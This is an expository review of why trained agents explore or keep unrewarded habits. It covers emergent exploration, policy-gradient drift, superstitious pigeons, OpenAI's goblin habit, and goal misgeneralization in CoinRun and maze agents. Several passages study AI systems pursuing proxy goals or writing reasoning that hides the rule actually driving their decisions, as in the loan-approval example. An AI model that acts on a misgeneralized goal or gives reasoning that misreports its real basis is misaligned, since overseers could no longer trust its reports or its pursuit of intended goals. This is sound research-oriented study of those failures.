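An agent can also learn to explore without a bonus, because what it discovers can help it earn more later. Suppose one slot machine always pays 50p. Another pays either 20p every time or 70p every time, with equal probability, and the agent doesn't know which. The second machine pays 45p on average, so trying it costs an average of 5p. But half the time the agent will discover that it can earn an extra 20p in every later round, which is worth 10p per later round on average. Trying the second machine is therefore worthwhile unless the agent is playing the last round.

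Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tested whether an agent trained only for reward would learn to explore when exploring earns it nothing immediately. They expected this to require a task that repeats, a memory of earlier attempts, and training that gives early actions credit for later rewards.

In the main bandit task, an agent chose among three slot machines with hidden chances of paying out. After each episode there was a 1 in $n$ chance that new machines would replace the old ones, so a set of machines lasted $n$ episodes on average. The agent was a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, which the researchers fine-tuned to estimate the value of each action from a record of recent actions and rewards. It always took the action with the highest estimate, with no bonus for exploring and no deliberate randomness. It didn't explore during training,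 because the researchers trained it on records of random actions.

The other task was a gridworld called Frozen Lake, where the agent has to find a goal without falling into holes and earns more for arriving sooner. The map stayed the same for $n$ episodes on average. In both tasks, a score of 0 means matching random choice, and 1 means matching an agent that already knows the answer.

| Condition | Bandit | Gridworld |
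|---|---|---|
| Tasks repeat about 30 times, memory of 1,024 tokens | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| Tasks don't repeat | 0.043 | −0.050 |
| Very short memory | −0.052 (32 tokens) | −0.001 (64 tokens) |
| No credit for rewards in later episodes | No appreciable drop | 0.408 |

With both repetition and a long memory, the bandit agent beat Thompson sampling, a standard exploration method, which scored 0.614. Removing either one lowered the agent's performance to about the level of random choice.

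The bottom row of the table shows that the agent did about as well in the bandit task without credit for later episodes as it had with it. This surprised the researchers, because without that credit the agent should act only to maximize its next payout, and the 5p sacrifice in the example above can never be worth it.

Rentschler and Roberts explain this by analogy with Thompson sampling, which keeps a range of plausible payouts for each machine, draws one value from each range, and plays the machine with the highest draw. A machine with few tries has a wide range, so it sometimes gets the highest draw and is tried again. As evidence accumulates, the ranges narrow and the choices become more consistent. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that their model's estimates vary so erratically with the exact history it is given that they behave like random draws. They call this pseudo-Thompson sampling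 and acknowledge that it has no theoretical proof. In the gridworld, where the agent has to estimate rewards many steps ahead, they think the draws become less accurate, which would explain the fall to 0.408.

Their evidence for pseudo-Thompson sampling is that the agent's choices varied a lot between runs with the same machines at first, and less as it gained experience. But an agent that always picked the machine with the best record so far would show a similar pattern, because early luck makes different machines look best in different runs. A more informative test would be to give the agent histories with the same wins and losses for each machine, but in different orders. If its choices still varied most when it had little evidence, pseudo-Thompson sampling would be much more plausible.

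### Does a high score show exploration?

Rentschler and Roberts infer exploration mainly from the reward the agent earned, arguing that agents that explore find better strategies. When the machines change after every episode, even perfect exploration earns nothing extra, because the agent can never use what it finds. An agent with a 32-token memory forgets what it finds. The ablations are therefore harder to interpret, because in both cases the score would collapse whether or not the agent had stopped exploring.

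The gridworld evidence is more direct because the researchers recorded where the agent went. On one map, over ten trials, it spent 9.1% of its time in holes during the first three episodes and 0.2% from the eighth episode onwards, while its time at the goal rose from 0% to 2.1%. In some trials it found the goal early by chance and stopped exploring, as we would expect if it explored for reward. In others it kept walking into walls. To show that exploration disappears in the ablations, researchers would need to count something like how often the agent picks an action it has rarely tried over one that has earned more reward.

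### Variety as a by-product of several tries

Scoring an agent by the best of several attempts can also produce exploration. Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying*, call this objective ReMax. For $M$ attempts it is

$$J_M = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(r_1, r_2, \dots, r_M)\right],$$

where $r_i$ is the value of the action chosen on attempt $i$.

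In one of their examples, exactly one of two machines pays 1, and the right-hand machine is the good one with probability 0.75. With a single attempt, an agent should always choose the right-hand machine. With two attempts, choosing the same machine twice wastes the second. If the agent has to use the same probability $p$ of going right on both attempts, it expects

$$J_2 = 0.75\,[1-(1-p)^2] + 0.25\,[1-p^2].$$

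This is highest at $p = 0.75$, where it equals about 0.81, compared with 0.75 for always going right. Training for the best of two attempts would therefore teach the agent to go left a quarter of the time, even though it gets no reward for exploring.

Nishimori and colleagues built the ReMax objective into a standard learning algorithm, using estimated values instead of real second attempts. On Craftax, a larger relative of Crafter, the agent earned 11.87% of the maximum reward. The ordinary algorithm earned 9.31%, or 11.66% with a bonus for varied actions, so ReMax had about the same effect as the bonus. They report that the behaviour looked more like random variation than structured information-gathering. ReMax therefore explains an agent that varies its choices better than one that systematically searches every side room.

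This may matter for language models, because some training for reasoning tasks uses a related score that gives credit if any of several attempts succeeds. Developers who only wanted correct answers may have rewarded a model for variety by training it this way.

### Rewards selected for what they lead to

So far the designers have chosen the reward and training has adjusted the policy, but a selection process can also set the reward, as evolution did for animals. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) separated an agent's fitness, which measures how well it does over its whole life, from the reward it learns from at each moment. They then searched for the reward function that led to the highest fitness.

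In one experiment, an agent lived for 20,000 steps in a small grid with two boxes. Its fitness was the number of times it ate. There was no food for the first 10,000 steps. After that, every closed box contained food, which escaped unless the agent opened the box and ate immediately. The researchers compared about 54,000 reward functions. The best one gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise, so opening boxes reduced its penalty. The agent opened boxes throughout the first half, although this did nothing for its fitness then, and already knew how to open them when food appeared. Agents rewarded only for eating still had to learn how to get the food.

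Opening boxes earned the agent reward all along and improved its fitness later. Someone who knew only that fitness meant eating would have thought thousands of those openings were pointless.

Exploration may need to continue throughout an agent's life. In a second experiment in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, a worm appeared at the end of one of three corridors and, once eaten, reappeared in another. The agent couldn't see the worm from a distance, and its model of the world was based on the false assumption that each observation contained all the relevant information. When rewarded only for eating, the agent got stuck and ate about one worm in 10,000 steps, while an agent that moved at random ate 61. With the best reward function, which gave most of its weight to actions not taken recently, the agent ate 409. Much of that function's benefit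 came from compensating for the agent's faulty model.

Selection favours what worked in the environments it covered, which can fail in other environments. Metoyer searched for intrinsic rewards based on four simple events, such as picking something up or seeing a new view. The selected reward helped on a task outside the search, raising average success over training from 0.004 to 0.457. Metoyer then retrained agents on one of the original tasks with an extra action that collected the whole intrinsic reward at once. Average success was 0.136, compared with 0.829 without the extra action.

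An observer might think an agent that keeps pressing a useless button has a strange goal, when in fact the designer rewards it for pressing. Comparing the number of presses with random choice can also mislead. Late in training, the rewarded agents pressed the button in 7.9% of steps, less than the 14.3% expected from choosing among seven actions at random. But agents whose button did nothing pressed it in only 0.004% of steps. These unrewarded agents are the better comparison because they show how often an agent still presses a merely useless button after training.

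Selection can also work without a reward function. *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) describes simulated agents that changed only through mutation and survival, and evolved long journeys between food and water. So an agent with no training reward may still descend from agents whose travels helped them survive.

### Would a capable agent need to play?

The writer Gwern argues in *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play* that play and curiosity solve problems that many artificial systems don't have. A kitten has to practise pouncing because nobody can copy an adult cat's brain into it. A robot cat could start with the weights of an experienced one, and a fleet could share what each robot learns. On this view, curiosity is useful only if the world is unpredictable enough to be worth investigating and the agent can remember what it finds and has enough time left to benefit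 from it.

Gwern adds that an ideal agent might look curious without valuing information for its own sake. It would investigate only when it expected to gain more than it gave up. A population could also explore without any curious individuals if each agent stubbornly followed a different theory of the world and the others learned from the results.

This is a convincing argument that capable agents may not need a drive to explore, but they could still have one. Designers add such drives deliberately, and training can produce tendencies that an ideal agent would lack. In the worm experiment, a drive to explore helped because the agent's model was wrong in a way that more planning couldn't fix. This suggests that the drive's usefulness may depend on whether the agent's model has such faults. A more capable system has fewer of them, but probably still has some.

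An agent that explores only to benefit from what it learns should explore more when the information is more valuable to it. An agent that keeps investigating when the findings can't help it is either misjudging their value or exploring for another reason.

### Retraining without the benefit

The most direct check on these explanations is to train the system again without the suspected benefit.

| Suspected benefit | What to change in retraining |
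|---|---|
| Designers paid for exploration | Set the weight $\beta$ to zero |
| Information helped in later episodes | Change the task after every episode |
| Training scored the best of several attempts | Score one attempt at a time |
| Exploring revealed a shortcut or a hazard | Remove the shortcut or hazard |

If exploration disappears across several training seeds while the agent remains competent, the agent had learned it for that benefit. Competence matters because a change can damage more than intended. For example, an agent trained without a bonus may never find the exit, and then we learn little from its failure to visit side rooms. Researchers could avoid this by placing the exit closer at first, so that agents learn the task with or without the bonus. They should also measure exploration directly, because scores can be ambiguous, as in the bandit experiment.

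If a system retrained without the suspected benefit still explores, that benefit wasn't necessary for exploration. This doesn't show that exploration is a goal, since another benefit may have been enough by itself, or the behaviour may be a by-product. A language model may also have picked up the habit from human text before reinforcement learning began, in which case repeating only the last stage of training wouldn't remove it. Repeating all the stages is usually far too expensive for a large model, and outsiders can't do it. A smaller system trained in a similar way may be the best available substitute, though it may not behave the same.

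### When exploration outlives its reward

Even a clear result from retraining shows only how the behaviour originated. A person who started walking for their health may come to walk for its own sake. Similarly, a system could come to pursue a behaviour it learned for reward, even where that behaviour no longer earns any.

Animals remain drawn to exploring even when it doesn't lead to food. Under some conditions, hungry rats prefer exploring an unfamiliar space to eating. Some psychologists used to think that animals explored because exploring had previously led to food or other basic rewards. Singh, Lewis and colleagues explain that most gave up this view because a signal that is attractive only because food follows it loses its appeal unless food still follows it at least occasionally, and exploration keeps its appeal without this.

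The equivalent for an AI system would be to remove the benefit of exploring, continue training, and see how quickly the exploring fades. But the result would be hard to interpret. Exploring that doesn't reduce reward may survive as a habit, like the harmless detour to the lamp. If exploring does reduce reward, training may remove it even if it had become a goal, since further training can change goals too.

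Freezing the weights avoids that problem, but a frozen policy can't unlearn anything, so we should expect its habits to persist after they stop earning reward. How the exploration persists when circumstances change is therefore more informative than whether it persists.

Suppose an agent is trained in mazes that usually stay the same for many episodes but sometimes change after every episode. It has enough memory to notice which kind of maze it is in. Researchers then freeze its weights and put it in mazes that change after every episode, so a map of the side rooms is useless by the next one.

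- An agent that explores for later reward should cut back once its experience shows that nothing carries over.
- An agent with a fixed habit should keep making its usual detours, even into rooms it has just seen.
- An agent with a learned goal of finding out what is in the rooms should skip those it has seen, find another way into those it hasn't, and do so even when this delays the exit.

The training has to include both mazes that repeat and mazes that don't. An agent trained only on mazes that repeat has had no chance to learn when exploring stops being useful, so it might search every new room simply because searching had always led to reward before.

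## Which unrewarded habits are accidents of training?

A frozen agent that keeps making a useless detour must have acquired the habit before it was frozen, often by accident. Training makes an agent more likely to repeat whatever it did before a reward, including actions that did nothing to earn it.

### Randomness that designers add

Some aimless behaviour comes from random sampling, not habit. *Efficient Entropy for Policy Gradient with Multidimensional Action Space* (2018) describes how an agent draws each action at random from the probabilities in its policy. An agent that turns left with probability 0.9 and otherwise turns right will turn right about one time in ten by chance.

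Designers also reward variety, so that the agent doesn't settle too early on a mediocre strategy. The usual method is an entropy bonus. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probabilities:

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log \pi(a \mid s).$$

The entropy $H$ of the agent's action choices is zero if the agent always takes the same action and about 0.69 if it splits evenly between two. Training raises reward plus $\alpha H$, where $\alpha$ sets how much weight variety gets.

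Suppose the direct route earns 1, a detour earns 0.9 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The best policy under this combined score takes the detour with probability $1/(1+e^{0.1/0.1})$, or about 27% of the time. How often it takes such a detour depends on how much reward it loses by doing so, not on what lies at the end. Replacing a lamp there with a bucket should change nothing, while retraining with a smaller $\alpha$ should make the detours rarer.

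### Credit for everything in a successful episode

Credit assignment means working out which actions led to a reward. Basic policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly towards higher reward, do little of this. They make every action in a successful episode more probable. If the agent circled a pillar before it found the exit, it becomes more likely to circle the pillar again. Over many episodes, training favours useful actions because they occur more often in successes than in failures, but nothing systematically removes harmless but unnecessary ones.

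Language models have the same problem. In an example from the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a program passes all its tests, but the reward doesn't show which design choice was essential. Many training methods give every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response the same credit. In an example from *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026), a model wrote a database query with one wrong column, and a standard method credited the whole query, including the error. *Video-FLAIR* (2026) describes a similar problem with filler and hedging phrases.

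### Two corridors that make no difference

Suppose a maze has a left and a right corridor of equal length. Both lead to the exit, and every episode earns a reward of 1. A single number $z$ determines the probability $p$ of going left:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

At $z = 0$, the agent goes left half the time. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, changes $z$ after each episode by

$$\Delta z = \begin{cases} \eta\, r\,(1-p) & \text{if the agent went left} \\ -\eta\, r\, p & \text{if it went right,} \end{cases}$$

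where $r$ is the reward and $\eta$ is the step size. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) uses the same two terms, $1-p$ and $-p$, for a model choosing between two answers. Real training takes small steps, but $\eta = 1$ makes the effect easy to see. Here is one possible run:

| Episode | Corridor taken | Change in $z$ | New $z$ | New probability of left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0.00 | 50% |
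| 1 | left | +0.50 | 0.50 | 62% |
| 2 | left | +0.38 | 0.88 | 71% |
| 3 | left | +0.29 | 1.17 | 76% |
| 4 | right | −0.76 | 0.41 | 60% |
| 5 | left | +0.40 | 0.81 | 69% |

Going left, which the agent does with probability $p$, raises $z$ by $1-p$, and going right, which it does with probability $1-p$, lowers $z$ by $p$. The expected change in $z$ is therefore always $p(1-p) - (1-p)p = 0$, yet after five episodes this agent prefers the left corridor by more than two to one.

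Chance can push the agent much further toward one corridor, because each choice makes the same choice more likely next time. The agent would take the same corridor in all of its first ten episodes in about 13% of runs, compared with 0.2% if it chose by tossing a fair coin. After ten episodes in those runs, it would choose that corridor 91% of the time.

Since the average push is zero, nothing pulls the policy back to the middle either. At 99% left, the agent tries the right corridor only once in a hundred episodes, and one try lowers the figure only to about 97%. If training never ended, the policy would eventually wander back, but it would spend longer and longer stretches near one extreme or the other. When developers stop training, the agent keeps whatever preference it has. Smaller steps only delay the drift. With steps a tenth of the size, it takes roughly a hundred times as many episodes.

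Even a habit that lowers reward can survive this way. If the left corridor earns 0.04 less than the right and the agent goes left with probability $p$, the average push against going left is $p(1-p) \times 0.04$ per episode. This is 0.01 when the agent goes left half the time, but only 0.0004 when it goes left 99% of the time, because it so rarely tries the right corridor.

Many methods subtract the average reward first and reinforce only what did better than average. In this maze, that would stop the drift completely. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) points out that a group of attempts provides no training signal when all its rewards are equal. But in most real tasks the agent sometimes fails for unrelated reasons, so turning left is reinforced after a lucky episode and discouraged after an unlucky one. These updates still average to zero, but each one is no longer zero, so the drift returns.

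Trained agents show lopsided preferences of this kind. Charniak (2020), in *Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes*, trained policy-gradient agents on small grids and, where two moves were equally good, measured the difference between the agent's probabilities of choosing each. The difference would be 0 for an even split and 1 for an agent that always chose the same move. If every split were equally likely, the average would be 0.5. The agents averaged between 0.70 and 0.81, depending on how many grids they had trained on. An entropy bonus lowered the average only to between 0.54 and 0.67, perhaps partly because Charniak reduced the bonus as training went on.

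*ENVS* (2026), which trains agents to operate computer programs through their screens, explains that such narrowing compounds because each update draws its examples from an already narrower policy. It adds that this kind of training cannot make choices more varied without an entropy bonus. This claim seems too strong, at least for the corridors, where the fourth episode made choices more varied by chance.

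### Superstition in pigeons

The psychologist B. F. Skinner described something similar in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948). He put hungry pigeons in a cage where food appeared every 15 seconds whatever they did. Six of the eight birds developed clear habits. One turned anticlockwise, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner, and two swung their heads from side to side. Skinner proposed that each bird did more of whatever it happened to be doing when food arrived, which made it more likely to be doing the same thing when food next arrived.

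One bird acquired a hop from side to side. When Skinner stopped the food, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it nearly gave up. When he restarted the food, the bird hopped again. But after he extinguished the hop a second time and restarted the food, the bird began walking around the cage instead and never returned to hopping. The cage and the feeding schedule were the same, so a different accident is a natural explanation for the different habit.

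Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the procedure and recorded what the birds did in each second between feedings. Just after food, the birds did various things, such as turning or flapping their wings. Towards the next feeding they converged on pecking, mostly at the wall that held the food hopper. In the first few sessions, three of the four birds had mainly kept their heads in the hopper opening, and they were most often doing this when food arrived. Pecking then abruptly replaced this behavior, even though accidental reinforcement should have strengthened it.

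Pigeons eat by pecking, so the birds seem to have had the behaviour already. The first four birds in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior* (1985) behaved almost identically, bobbing their heads and stepping back and forth along the hopper wall, though none pecked it. Timberlake and Lucas concluded that such behaviour probably consists of parts of the species' normal feeding behaviour, which regular food deliveries set off.

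Similarity between individuals is good evidence against pure accident, provided that they weren't already behaving alike when the rewards came. Skinner had noted that pigeons all do much the same thing for a couple of seconds after eating, but he thought their behaviour would be quite varied after ten seconds. Timberlake and Lucas fed theirs every 15 seconds, so by his estimate the birds should no longer have been behaving alike when food arrived. Skinner stood by his account, and wrote decades later in *Upon Further Reflection* that the ritual's form was unpredictable. Both sides may be partly right, since pigeons could have a small set of likely habits while chance influences which of them a bird settles on. Timberlake and Lucas also found that earlier training and deliberate rewards could modify the behaviour within limits.

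### Random rewards for language models

Pre-training gives a language model its initial habits, much as an animal's species does. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models random rewards for their answers to mathematics problems, a close parallel to Skinner's free food. One model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, already tended to write computer code in its reasoning without running it. With these rewards, it did so over 90% of the time, up from 65%, and its accuracy on a standard test rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Models from other families often did not improve.

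Shao and colleagues blame clipping, a limit on how much one update can change a probability. They argue that it favours behaviour that is already common. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) leaves the question open and lists two rival explanations for the gain in accuracy: the model may have seen the test problems during pre-training, or random rewards may harm stronger models less.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested the effect of the starting model separately from that of the rewards. They took two versions of the model OLMo-2, one from the end of pre-training and one from early in the next stage, which used more carefully selected data. They then trained both on the same responses with the same random rewards. Over 16 runs, the earlier version's accuracy rose by 0.6 percentage points on average and the later one's by 4.5, but in one run the later version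 rose from 13.5% to 80%. The starting model therefore influenced what random rewards could do, but chance also made an enormous difference between runs from the same model. Because the experiment measured accuracy, it doesn't show that useless habits vary as widely, though it would be surprising if they didn't vary at all.

### The goblins

Training can also produce a pointless habit by rewarding it without anyone noticing. The grader, the program or model that scores answers in training, may give higher scores for something its designers never meant to reward.

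OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a case. After the company released GPT-5.1 in late 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%, mostly in metaphors. The habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that it was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the model. Responses with this setting made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", nearly 80 times the rate in other responses.

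The prompt for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language, which explained part of the difference. To explain the rest, OpenAI compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to be higher for the outputs that mentioned these creatures.

This reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but goblins became more common without the prompt too, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI thinks the habit spread partly because training rewarded playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, and developers then used model-written answers for further fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and a search found other frequently mentioned creatures, including raccoons, trolls and pigeons.

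OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. By then, GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 had, although it never had that personality. OpenAI added an instruction to its programming tool Codex not to mention such creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant" (reproduced in Willison, 2026).

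The explanation is convincing because OpenAI could inspect the reward directly. Retraining GPT-5.4 without that reward would have been stronger evidence, because it would have shown how much of the habit came from the grader and how much from the recycled text. Outsiders, who could neither inspect the reward nor retrain the model, would have seen only that several generations of the model kept returning to the same subject in unrelated conversations, for no apparent benefit.

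Nothing in the account suggests that the models were trying to bring up goblins. A model with that goal should steer conversations towards them, and if it couldn't use the word, it might describe goblins without naming them. The Codex instruction is a crude test for such a goal, but compliance would be only weak evidence against one, because the model's training to follow instructions could override the goal.

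### Reasoning that the answer doesn't need

Many language models write out reasoning before they answer, and training often rewards only the final answer. If some of that reasoning makes no difference to the answer, training puts no particular pressure on the model to drop it, much as with the corridors.

*Vestigial reasoning in RL* argues that much of this text is a leftover from training. Its main example is a model that learned to approve or reject loan applications by a hidden rule, such as approving only Canadians. The model wrote plausible reasoning that often didn't mention the rule, but its decisions followed the rule 99.5% of the time. When the researcher Andy Arditi made it answer without reasoning, its decisions still followed the rule 73.6% of the time, or 81.3% with a prompt that didn't ask for reasoning.

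The post concludes that the reasoning is vestigial and attributes the drop in accuracy to the unfamiliar format, but some of the reasoning may have helped the model answer correctly. If approvals and rejections are about equally common, guessing would be right half the time, so removing the reasoning eliminated between a third and a half of the model's advantage over guessing. A better test would be to retrain the model briefly to answer directly, so that the format was familiar, and see whether its accuracy returned to its earlier level.

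Text can also help a model without making sense to a reader. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small models to solve mazes by writing out search steps first. Reinforcement learning made the solutions more accurate but did not consistently make the written steps more valid. Models trained on steps copied from unrelated mazes did about as well as those trained on correct ones. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, did the same with school mathematics, using imitation alone. Their models solved 82% of familiar problems while writing steps that belonged to other problems. The irrelevant steps did not substitute for real ones on problems longer than any in training, where accuracy fell to between 16% and 20%. Always answering zero would have scored about 15% on those problems.

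If useless reasoning persists because credit is assigned indiscriminately, assigning credit more precisely should reduce it. *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (2026) supports this. The share of reasoning steps that never lead to the final answer fell substantially under a method that assigns credit by how the steps depend on one another. A length penalty may have a similar effect, because extra text would then lower the reward. A commenter on *Vestigial reasoning in RL* raises this objection, and its author agrees that a penalty would probably remove the useless reasoning.

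A comment on *The unintelligibility is ours* quotes an unreadable phrase from the reasoning of OpenAI's model o3, "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", and suggests that the model's language drifted because no reward kept it close to ordinary English. The repetition makes it seem unlikely that such phrases are an efficient private code. But the drift explanation is a guess from a few striking examples, and another stage of training could have pushed the model towards these words. Deleting or replacing the strange passages and checking the answers would at least show whether the answers depend on them.

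### Comparing training seeds

If a habit is an accident of training, it should vary between agents trained with the same recipe but different seeds. The seed-comparison test therefore trains several such agents and measures the habit in each one separately. In the maze with two corridors, some agents should end up preferring the left and others the right. Averaging their results would hide these differences, just as it would have hidden the differences between the fruit flies on the carousel.

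The test needs more than a few seeds. If each agent settles on a side by chance, three agents will all agree a quarter of the time, while ten will all agree only about 0.2% of the time. For a single commercial model, or a single report of an agent that left its assigned task, there is usually no second seed to compare.

| Test | What a training by-product predicts | When this can mislead |
|---|---|---|
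| Retrain with new seeds | The habit changes or disappears in some runs | A flawed grader or a shared starting model can produce the same habit every time |
| Block the usual route | The agent gives up or repeats the blocked movement | An agent with a goal may be unable to find another route |
| Move the object | The agent goes to the old place | The agent's goal may be the place itself |

Agreement between seeds shows that a habit has a systematic cause, but the cause needn't be a goal. For example, a grader that gives higher scores to mentions of goblins will do so in every run. Language models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained network also share its habits, so changing the seed for fine-tuning can't show whether a habit began as an accident of pre-training.

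Moving the object can also give ambiguous results. Charniak trained other agents with a different method, one that estimates the value of each move, and then moved the reward to a new square. An agent trained with one reward location still headed for the old square. This rules out a general goal of reaching the reward marker, but a fixed habit and a goal of reaching that particular square would both produce the same behavior. Putting a wall across the usual path would help distinguish them.

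Differences between seeds don't rule out a goal either. Suppose the exit was under a lamp in every training maze. One agent might learn to seek the lamp and another the exit, since both would earn full reward, and chance early in training could decide which. The two agents would then behave differently once the lamp and the exit were in separate rooms. But each would still find its way to its own target from unfamiliar starting points and around new walls, unlike an agent that had merely drifted into a preference for the left corridor.

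## How can choices that training never shaped reveal a learned goal?

An out-of-distribution test puts the agent in a situation unlike those it met in training, such as one where the lamp and the exit, previously always together, are in different rooms. Training never rewarded or discouraged a choice between the two rooms, so the agent's choice may show whether it learned to seek the lamp or the exit.

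### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues ran such a test in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), using a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for touching a coin. It trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

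This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal other than the one its designers meant to teach. The reward function correctly rewarded only coins, but in the training levels an agent that always headed for the right-hand end received just as much reward.

The agent might have learned to go right or to go to the wall. To find out which, the researchers made the end wall permeable, and the agent kept going through it each of the 114 times it got there. This rules out a goal of reaching the wall, but the agent could still be running right without having that as a goal.

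A maze experiment in the same study is better evidence of a goal. During training, a piece of cheese was always in the top right corner. When the researchers moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. Each maze had its own layout, so the agent couldn't have memorised the turns. Moving only up and right wouldn't always have worked either, because the route to a corner often leads away from it at first.

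Simply counting coins would have been misleading, because coins often lie on the way to the end of the level. In a follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the standard training collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

### Failure alone reveals no goal

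An agent that does badly in a new situation may lack the ability to act well there or may be pursuing the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) show the difference with an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. In training, a partner bot visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the partner with one that always took a wrong order. The agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles, even though it lost reward by doing so and could observe the loss. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map.

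The agent failed at its task both times, but only its behaviour with the misleading partner suggests a goal. Shah and colleagues attribute a goal only if the agent does badly in the new situation after doing well in training, visibly keeps its skills, and is nearly optimal at some non-trivial task. The task must be non-trivial because even an agent stuck in a corner is optimal at staying there. They don't require an inner "desire" or a representation of the goal inside the network, which fits the behavioural definition of a learned goal used here.

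### Checking what the agent succeeds at

If an agent is pursuing the wrong goal, it should score well on that goal. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, checked this directly. In one of their three environments, a mouse earned reward for reaching cheese that nearly always lay in the top left corner of a maze. The researchers suspected that the mouse had learned the proxy goal of going to the corner, so they scored the trained agents in three ways:

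- reward for cheese in familiar mazes, which was high, so training had worked;
- reward for cheese in mazes where it lay elsewhere, which was low, so the agents were failing at the intended goal;
- the reward they would have earned in those same mazes if reaching the corner had paid, which was high, so they could still find their way.

This proxy-return check is simple to run, and it distinguishes a misdirected agent from an incompetent one. But it can only confirm a proxy that somebody thought of, and an agent can score highly on an easy proxy by accident. Comparing its score with a random agent's on the same proxy would guard against mistaking an accidental high score for a learned goal.

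The study also helps explain why the wrong goal survives. If the cheese lies away from the corner in 1 maze in 1,000, and finding it earns a reward of at most 1, an agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 per maze on average, so training puts hardly any pressure on it to change. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels had greatly reduced the problem. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that ordinary training needed about 10% of such levels in the corner maze, but only about 1% in a maze where the proxy was a dish under the cheese.

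Their remedy is to train more often on levels with high regret, where

$$\text{regret} = \text{best possible reward} - \text{reward the agent earned}.$$

An agent that runs to an empty corner has high regret, so the method selects more mazes with the cheese elsewhere. In the corner maze, every version tested taught the agent to seek the cheese when only 1% of the available mazes distinguished seeking the cheese from going to the corner.

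### Did the agent like yellow?

An agent's goal is easy to misdescribe, even when the agent is clearly competent. Langosco and colleagues trained another maze agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 mazes, excluding those where the line blocked the way. The natural description is that it had learned to seek yellow things.

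Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents to investigate this in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They first noticed that the software shrinks each image before the network receives it, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. In many of the original mazes, the red line may have been invisible to the agent.

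Researchers redrew the objects, used small mazes without dead ends, and trained 100 agents that differed only in their training seeds. Most agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the line was green, many preferred it, while others still chose the gem.

Their explanation is that the network receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. If an agent has learned to find the yellow line through the green numbers, it can't tell a green line from the training object, so it goes to the line. An agent that relies on the red numbers can't easily detect the green line, so it goes to the gem. Both methods work equally well in training, and which one an agent learns is a matter of chance.

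The researchers tested this on plain black backgrounds. Agents that preferred a green line to a red one also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, as the explanation predicts. This relationship accounted for 56% of the variation between agents, so something else also affected their choices. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, perhaps because it had learned to seek the line shape.

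These agents had learned to reach a line, and the unfamiliar objects showed which feature they used to detect it. So it would be wrong to say that they had a goal of reaching yellow things.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also measured accidental choices by adding an invisible object to the maze. Agents stepped on it about 20% of the time on their way to the yellow line. In these mazes, even an agent with the strongest preference for one object would therefore choose it only about 80% of the time.

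### Choices between unfamiliar objects

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested preferences much more broadly. Their agents moved through random 8-by-8 mazes, which they saw from above. Reaching the goal object earned 1 point and ended the episode, each step that didn't reach it lost the agent 0.1 points, and an episode stopped after 200 steps.

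Each goal object had one of three colours (black, red or blue) and one of four shapes (cross, diamond, plus or ring). The researchers trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations. They then trained copies of these agents, 96 in all, on a second goal, such as a red cross after a blue diamond. They trained another 190 agents with a distractor in the maze, an object that gave no reward.

Every agent then faced pairs of objects. With green and two unfamiliar shapes added, there were 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. The researchers ran 100 episodes for each pair and recorded which object the agent reached first, if any. The agents had learned to reach one goal object at a time and had never been trained to choose between, say, a green ring and a black plus.

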